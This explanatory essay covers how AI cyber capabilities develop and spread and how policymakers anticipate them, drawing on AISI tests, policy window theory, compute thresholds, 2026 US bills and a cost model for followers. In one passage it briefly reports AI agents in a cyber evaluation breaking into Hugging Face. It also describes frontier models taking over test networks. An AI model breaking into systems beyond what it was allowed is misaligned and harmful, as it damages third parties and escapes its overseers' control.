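# Anticipating how AI develops and spreads before policy is made

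## What is being anticipated, and the terms used

Good rules for artificial intelligence (AI) take years to prepare, but the technology changes within months. Researchers in institutes, government foresight teams and AI companies therefore try to anticipate what AI systems may become able to do, who else may obtain those abilities, and which safeguards would still work by then. They use cost models, measurements of how fast one developer catches up with another, scenarios, wargames and probability forecasts. Much of this work is for officials and legislators, who tend to give a technology their full attention only briefly, often after an accident or an attack.

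### A cyber capability in 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

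Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to large technology, security and financial firms and to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws they found before anyone else had a comparable tool.

Others took about five months. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company held back the weights (the parameters that training produces) for two weeks of safety work, then published them. GLM-5.3 is therefore an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify.

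Estimates of how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported figures from Anthropic's tests that support this. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks built on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and this is one benchmark. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be the generation just before Mythos Preview. By either estimate, within half a year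 anyone could freely download a model with abilities equal or close to those Anthropic had thought too dangerous to publish.

The chain can then lead to an incident. Suppose a hospital network goes down and investigators trace the attack to an AI model. Ministers promise action, and legislators turn to existing proposals because a good one takes more than three weeks to draft. A *policy window* is a limited period like this, when a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide. GLM-5.3 had not set off such events by early October. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

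### Development, diffusion and mitigation

Three processes run through this story, and they run at different speeds.

*Development* is the growth in what the best models can do. It takes *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models, along with data, skilled staff and money. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend. Nobody could tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, partly because the tests were too easy to measure the two models' full abilities.

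*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more actors over time, whether the result is harmful or beneficial. It is usually called *proliferation* when the capability can cause serious harm and the observer treats its spread as a security problem. Both words can apply to the spread of the same model. For example, a criminal group may download GLM-5.3 to break into networks, while a hospital's IT department may download it to find weak points in its own. The *capability lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in models available to some wider group. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months for cyber skills in mid-2026.

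*Mitigation* is anything that reduces the harm, including safeguards inside models, limits on access, software patches and laws. How quickly it happens depends on institutions. The Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but each flaw still has to be patched on every machine that runs the software. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours, and to replace or take offline any internet-facing system they cannot patch or monitor. It also reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible and perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his staff commonly see.

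AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The *adaptation buffer* is a more general name for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. If a mitigation takes longer than this to put in place, the capability will be widely available before the mitigation is ready.

How far open-weight models trail the best closed models in ability depends on the speed of development as well as the lag in months. If the length of the tasks that the best closed model can handle doubles every $D$ months, and open-weight models follow the same curve $L$ months later, the best closed model can handle tasks $2^{L/D}$ times as long as the best open one. With a lag of four to seven months, that ratio is between 1.4 and 1.8 if the doubling time is eight months, and between 1.8 and 2.8 if it is 4.7 months. Faster doubling can therefore widen the gap in ability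 even when the lag stays the same. The wider gap does little to help defenders, because the open models that attackers can download are also improving at the faster rate.

Other work divides the subject similarly. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts the field's open questions into technical parameters (what AI will be able to do, and when), deployment parameters (who will develop and use it) and governance parameters (when and how intervention could work). Its deployment category mainly covers the first actors to develop and use advanced AI, while diffusion also includes everyone who follows them.

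Some policy disputes stem from disagreement about which process is faster. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems. This assumes that diffusion will outpace any control on models and that ordinary security work can keep up with it. The first assumption is plausible for a model whose weights are already public, but much less obvious for the ability to build the next model.

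### Training, access and effective use

A claim that a capability has spread can refer to the ability to train a model, access to a trained model, or the ability to use one effectively. These have different costs, and governments have different means of slowing or encouraging each.

Z.ai has the ability to train, since it had the chips, staff and practice environments to produce GLM-5.3 and can produce a successor. *Distillation* makes this easier for latecomers. A developer trains its model on the outputs of another, and its model acquires some of the other's abilities. How much carries over is uncertain. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it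 significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason. If this conjecture is right, copying a model's answers passes on common skills better than rare and difficult ones.

Access is much easier to get. A person can download GLM-5.3 without learning how to train a model. With a closed model, access runs through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model altogether. Governments can also restrict access to a closed model, but this can speed the spread of other models. In June 2026 the US government decided to block foreign access to Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which led to a worldwide suspension. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2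 gain ground* reports that customers then began to doubt the reliability of American AI, which gave Chinese developers an opening.

These controls disappear permanently once a model's weights are open. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines without monitoring. They still need compute to run the model, but not necessarily much money. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

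Effective use requires more than access. An attacker has to choose a target, connect the model to the right tools, notice when it is wrong and use what it finds. A hospital defending itself needs staff who can act on a list of two hundred weaknesses. In Lambert's example of GLM-5.3, thousands of people could have had the model for weeks without a known disaster. This is weak evidence of safety, because attackers do not disclose which model they used and investigations take time. It does show that people can have access to a model without using it effectively. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also separates access from use, with one heading for who develops AI and who can access it and another for how widely people adopt it.

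Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from measuring different things. Even estimates of access alone vary with the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched one from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber skills, a lag of six months or four. In November, an Israeli security firm, A Security, found no lag. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models at finding planted flaws in web applications. But the firm ran each model inside its own system of four cooperating agents. Because that system had expertise built in, the test is closer to a measure of effective use. The closed models listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* also come only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. Counting the companies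 that could afford to train such a model, or the armies that have put one into service, would each measure something different again.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with predictions of human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date is 69 years later because full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines.

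### AI in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Unlike the April network, it has strong security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

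The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and Help Net Security gives these caveats nearly as much space as the result. Still, eight months earlier the best model had succeeded against an undefended network only three times in ten.

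Haigh also expected open-weight models with comparable cyber skills to appear during 2027, based on the assumption that the lag would stay at AISI's recent figure of four to six months. AISI had warned in the summer, though, that its measurements did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps at the frontier.

### Scenarios, forecasts and kinds of uncertainty

Haigh's expectation is a *forecast*, a statement of how likely an outcome is by a given date. Events can prove it wrong, and people can score its accuracy. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of a possible future, which planners use to test their plans without claiming that it will happen. For example, they might ask what the health ministry would do in the first week if an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra appeared in March 2027, when a third of hospitals had not yet replaced their oldest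 servers. The exercise is useful even to people who think March is far too early, and the absence of such a model by April would not count against it.

Forecasts and scenarios can be used together. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to choose and shape scenarios, and they compare this with defence planning, where staff prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts in the past partly because knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not show a minister whether a given policy would change that chance.

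How much one can rely on forecasts depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. In the technical sense, *risk* means that the outcome is unknown but there are defensible probabilities for it, as insurers have for burglaries in a large city. Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. AI involves a lot of deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and dangers.

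The Government Office for Science distinguishes sharply between risk and uncertainty, holding that more data or calculation cannot reduce uncertainty. That seems too strict for some questions about AI. People once had to guess how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills, and several organisations now measure it, with results that differ by a few months. But there is no agreed model for how many attacks will follow from a given lag, so a precise probability would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever produced it.

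Anticipation in this sense is a matter of method and does not require endorsing a single future. Sarma and colleagues decline to back any forecast, and the Government Office for Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. A cost model can be sound, or a wargame badly designed, regardless of whether AI progress stalls in 2027 or speeds up.

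## Policy windows and the case for early analysis

The main argument against waiting to analyse each AI capability until it exists is that a policy window is rarely long enough to work out a good rule from scratch. Waiting would take less work, though, and analysts would know what they were dealing with.

### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews over four years with people working on health and transport in and around the US federal government. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently.

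In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should do something about. A statistic may get worse, or complaints about an existing programme may pile up. Sometimes a *focusing event*, something sudden and visible such as a plane crash, makes them pay attention to the subject. In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, congressional staff and academics write proposals and criticise each other's, often for years. Most proposals are dropped. Those that remain tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the national mood.

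A policy window opens when the problem stream or the political stream changes. A rule passes if somebody then joins a problem, a proposal and political support. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who attempt this. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", according to a line quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*.

The solution therefore often exists before the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon's example is federal money for urban mass transit. Its advocates presented largely the same proposal first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a cure for air pollution when the environmental movement grew, and then as a way to save fuel during the energy crisis of the 1970s.

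A summary of policy window theory at Commons Library, a collection of guides for campaigners, advises funders that research that only describes a problem is less likely to succeed than research that also makes a proposal and argues for it. For example, a measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier only describes a problem. For it to be useful when a policy window opens, somebody also has to work out which agency should test the models, under what legal power, and what happens if a model fails.

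### How windows open and close

Some windows are predictable, because elections, annual budgets and the expiry of programmes that a legislature must renew all have known dates. Focusing events are unpredictable, at least in their timing.

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if the measure they took was weak. They may try, fail, and decline to spend more effort on it. Another event may take over the news, or the people who cared may leave office. There may also be no workable proposal. Early analysis can help with this last cause but can do very little about the others. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one cost of badly managed agendas is that windows close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

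Kingdon based his theory on only one national government, and policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards than while they are open. His account gives a good reason to have proposals ready, but it does not show that rules based on such proposals work better once in force.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Kingdon's theory also leaves open whether anyone can know enough, early enough, to prepare a good proposal. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that the difficulty of knowing early enough is structural. To prevent harm from a technology, people must know what the harm will be while they can still change the technology, but early on they do not know its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and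 economic life. By then other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Open-weight models are an extreme case because developers lose control of them at release, and until then have only test results to indicate what attackers would do with them.

Collingridge thought that keeping the ability to correct mistakes was more promising than better forecasting, so he favored decisions that people can easily reverse or adjust. He traced the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. If he is right, some of the effort that goes into predicting AI would be better used to keep options open. But keeping options open also takes analysis. Some options disappear as a capability spreads, so somebody has to work out which steps cannot be undone and roughly when they will come.

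### 1946: the pathways to the bomb

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a position on the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer knew more about the bomb than any other member of the board. The board wrote what is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in about two months.

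The board traced the steps a country takes to get a bomb. The country has to mine uranium, either enrich it or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor, and then build the weapon. A civilian power programme shares most of these steps. The board concluded that a promise not to build bombs, backed only by inspection, would fail, because inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that was legal in itself.

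The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the uranium supply and run the dangerous plants. A country that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for, and other countries would have some warning before it had a bomb. Less dangerous work, such as research with radioactive isotopes, could stay under national control.

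President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before controls began, while the United States wanted to keep its bombs until controls were in place. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

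Historians disagree about whether Baruch's changes caused the plan to fail. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way and seems unlikely to have let a foreign authority run Soviet uranium mines on any terms. The problem was plain and a detailed proposal existed, but the two governments whose agreement mattered most wanted different things, and better technical work could not have changed that.

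The board's analysis outlasted its plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, tracks the same materials the board had chosen as the point of control, although it inspects plants rather than owning them.

### 2023: compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Two governments adopted one within about six weeks of each other in late 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT had led heads of government to take up AI.

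President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including their security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In December, negotiators on the EU's AI Act agreed on a threshold of $10^{25}$. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was trained with about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

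Much of the groundwork was several years old. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a much larger dataset in 2022. In early 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how governments could verify large training runs by monitoring chips. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave $10^{26}$ operations as an example of a possible legal threshold.

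The European Commission built its 2021 draft of the AI Act around particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, so the draft had no compute threshold. Negotiators later needed a way to single out the most capable general-purpose models, and researchers had already worked out how to do this using training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, while nobody knows the model's abilities until later. A high threshold also avoids placing requirements on small companies.

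The matching figure of $10^{26}$ does not prove that the White House took it from the July paper. More importantly, the research supported using compute as a measure much better than it supported any particular number. Nobody had shown that serious danger begins at $10^{26}$ operations, and Anderljung and colleagues had offered the figure as an illustration.

President Trump revoked the executive order, and with it the federal threshold, on 20 January 2025. This was less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the Commerce Department had not yet finished the detailed reporting rule. The European threshold stayed in law. Its duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. California's 2025 frontier AI law, written by state senator Scott Wiener, kept the American figure of $10^{26}$ operations to define a frontier model.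 Whether training compute still identifies the most dangerous models is a separate, technical question.

### 2026: incidents, an accord and an election

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates models, found that about 700 agents took part. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks these two events did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He favours strong regulation and doesn't measure the events' effect, but his account fits the fact that several of the bills described below are about agents that break into computer systems.

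Focusing events also influence which problem gets attention. The summer's incidents involved agents that US companies were running themselves, and the bills that followed mostly place duties on those companies. The release of GLM-5.3 produced no comparable response. An analyst who had prepared only for the spread of open-weight models would have had little relevant analysis to offer in the autumn.

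In September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary, relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, and allows for later regulation. It could have closed the policy window in the first way Kingdon describes, by letting everyone feel that the problem was being dealt with, but calls for binding rules continued.

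The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

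The 56 per cent figure is a weaker mandate for safety rules than it sounds, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres on the same day, and some of the 56 per cent may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the result. In a separate October survey cited by National Law Review, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

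### What is ready for January 2027

The new Congress will have many existing proposals to start from. The table lists the main safety proposals described by Crowell & Moring and by Lau and colleagues.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; Trahan is rewriting it |
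| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |
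| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue operators and developers | Proposed bill |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers liable for harm from conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it | Discussion draft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) | Direct the federal standards institute, NIST, to set standards for the secure use of AI agents | Proposed bill |
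| SAFE AI Act | Warner (Democrat) | Create a NIST-led process to test and verify models | Part of a framework released in July |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned |

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. They will still have the text and whatever support they have gathered. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published a framework of six principles, including independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

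Congress has many AI proposals, but AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law. Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks, tax them or rely on liability. Congress also has not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, and the question is unresolved even in the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the bipartisan bills. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rule, and Obernolte has not agreed to it.

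Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. The Democrats have 56 seats, so they need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House when every member votes. If all Democrats voted together, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Several Republicans have proposed their own AI rules, so Wiblin considers 60 votes achievable, but he doubts that a strong bill could get 67.

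Congress can take some steps without overriding a veto. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents. Congress can also attach measures to bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill. It was already considering chip export controls for that bill when a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive in November gave the controls' sponsors a new opportunity. In the same month, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

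People who agree that now is the time to prepare still disagree about what to prepare. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats the veto as a reason to write light rules that Trump would sign. Wiblin expects another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and wants people to draft legislation for the weeks after it. He predicts that legislators who know less about AI will get involved then, along with a public that wants companies restrained. If he is right, a proposal designed to disturb the industry as little as possible will look inadequate, even if it is carefully written.

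### How well people predict windows

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the session after it. He was trying to use unanimous consent, which any senator can block, to pass a narrower bill for a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves.

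Seven weeks later, voters elected a Congress much more favourable to AI regulation. This does not make the September report wrong, since its judgement that the window was shut applied only to action before the election, and Kennedy was speaking of that period and the session just after it. But the headline gave no time limit, and anyone who put a draft away because of it would have made a mistake. Even when the date of a window is known, what it makes possible can be hard to predict. Everyone had known the date of the election for years, but Wiblin describes the size of the result as far larger than anyone had predicted.

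It is also too early to say that January will bring a real window for safety legislation. According to National Law Review, hearings and targeted measures are likely, but comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach before attention turns to the 2028 presidential race, unless there is a major AI incident. The forecast therefore depends on whether and when such an incident happens, which nobody knows.

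Some of the confusion comes from the word "window". The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* uses it to mean the period in which governments can shape AI before it becomes entrenched, which is closer to Collingridge's concern than to Kingdon's. That period can shrink while political interest grows, and both were probably happening in the autumn of 2026.

Since policy windows are so hard to predict, it makes little sense to wait until one seems near before starting the analysis. Analysts have to begin a two-year project before they know whether anyone will want it.

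### Early analysis and early regulation

Preparing early also carries a risk, because lawmakers who write rules before they understand a technology may put mistaken assumptions into law. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, fears that the EU's AI Act was premature and could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops. The Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre expects it to be difficult to amend. The Centre also wants governments to do more foresight, using scenarios alongside quantified projections.

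These positions are compatible because analysis is easier to correct than regulation. An analyst who gets a number wrong can publish a correction the next month, but a legislature that writes the wrong number into law may need a new majority to change it, and by then companies will have organised themselves around the old rule.

The distinction fits the events of 1946 well. Lilienthal's board made at least one serious technical mistake. It thought nuclear fuel could be "denatured" to make it very hard to use in a bomb, and it was willing to leave such fuel under national control. This turned out to be far too optimistic for plutonium. Because the plan never became a treaty, the mistake did little damage, and later negotiators could discard it and keep the sound part of the analysis.

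In 2023, a figure that researchers had offered as an example in July matched the one in a presidential order in October. Officials in a hurry use what is available, and a number is easier to copy into a legal text than the caveats attached to it. The way officials wrote the rules limited this risk. The executive order made $10^{26}$ a provisional figure until the Commerce Secretary set better conditions. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without reopening the whole law, so the threshold is easier to correct than the objection suggests. Collingridge would have approved of both provisions. The American rule was also easy to reverse, and it was later revoked.

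Most of the 2026 proposals are still drafts, so there is time to find their mistaken assumptions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without authorisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already shown the second ability. The ban might cover nothing that exists today if a system has to meet every criterion in the definition, but it could cover models that companies already sell if one or two are enough. Its sponsors can add a few words to clarify how many criteria are required before they reintroduce the bill.

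## Estimating when more developers can afford a capability

Most of the American bills drafted in 2026 place duties on the companies that train frontier models, which works only while there are few of them. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training compute, but repeating the result gets cheaper every year. A simple cost model based on that decline can give a rough date for when more developers will be able to afford the capability.

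### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer starts with a sum of money $i$ to spend on training compute. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys, converts the money into a compute budget $b$:

$$b = f_h(i)$$

Algorithmic efficiency then converts the compute into performance $p$, which is something measurable, such as accuracy on a test:

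$$p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

*Compute efficiency* is the performance a developer gets per dollar. It improves over time because chip makers offer more operations per dollar and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations for the same result.

On a graph of performance against investment, these improvements move the curve up and to the left. Reaching a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A developer with a fixed budget can also reach a higher level of performance (the *performance effect*).

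The access effect can be large. Training a program to correctly label 93 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly four each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall by a factor of about three each year.

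The model predicts performance, which Pilz and colleagues distinguish from capabilities, the problems a system can solve in the real world. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly. Someone therefore has to judge which level of performance is dangerous before using the model to predict when others will reach it.

### How long a follower waits

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only schematically. If the improvement is steady, though, the access effect also gives a waiting time. Let $C$ be what the first developer paid for training compute, $B$ a follower's budget, and $g$ the factor by which compute efficiency improves each year, which is the yearly gain in hardware multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithms. After $t$ years the same performance costs $C/g^t$. The follower can afford it once this cost has fallen to $B$, which happens when $g^t = C/B$,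 so

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the first developer spent $500 million and the follower has $5 million. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price-performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, a gain of 1.41 times a year. If algorithms also improve 3 times a year, the follower can afford the capability after about 3.2 years. The wait falls to 2.2 years if algorithms improve 6 times a year, and to 1.0 year if they improve 60 times.

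Because the formula uses logarithms, the waiting time is much less uncertain than the rate of algorithmic progress. Changing that rate by a factor of 20 changes the wait by a factor of only about three. A larger budget also shortens the wait less than proportionally. A follower with $50 million still waits half as long as one with $5 million. A follower that starts with $5 million and doubles its budget every year waits 2.2 years, even at the slowest of the three rates.

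Even if algorithms become only 3 times more efficient each year, a developer with one per cent of the leader's budget could train a model as good as the leader's current one after about as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act.

### How fast algorithms improve

The three rates come from different kinds of study. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in 2024, using language models released between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. Two other methods in the paper gave rates of 10 and 20 times a year.

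The sixtyfold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The average of these rates, using weights he chose, is about 60 times a year, while the median is 16. He expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

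Among the scores that Scher counted, the yearly fall ranged from about 9-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on a few very large falls. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the average, since almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was also suspected of inflating the average, and got an average of 44 and the same median. The critic conceded that these models did not explain the result but still preferred the median. For one particular score, the critic's prediction implied a 13-fold fall over the next year, which Scher also thought quite likely.

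Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates. Its author's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It also shows why a single pair of models is a poor basis for an estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, algorithms would improve more than 200-million-fold.

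The table shows how many years followers with three different budgets would have to wait, again assuming that the first model cost $500 million and that hardware improves by a factor of 1.41 each year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Where the rate comes from | $50 million budget | $5 million budget | $500,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
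| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
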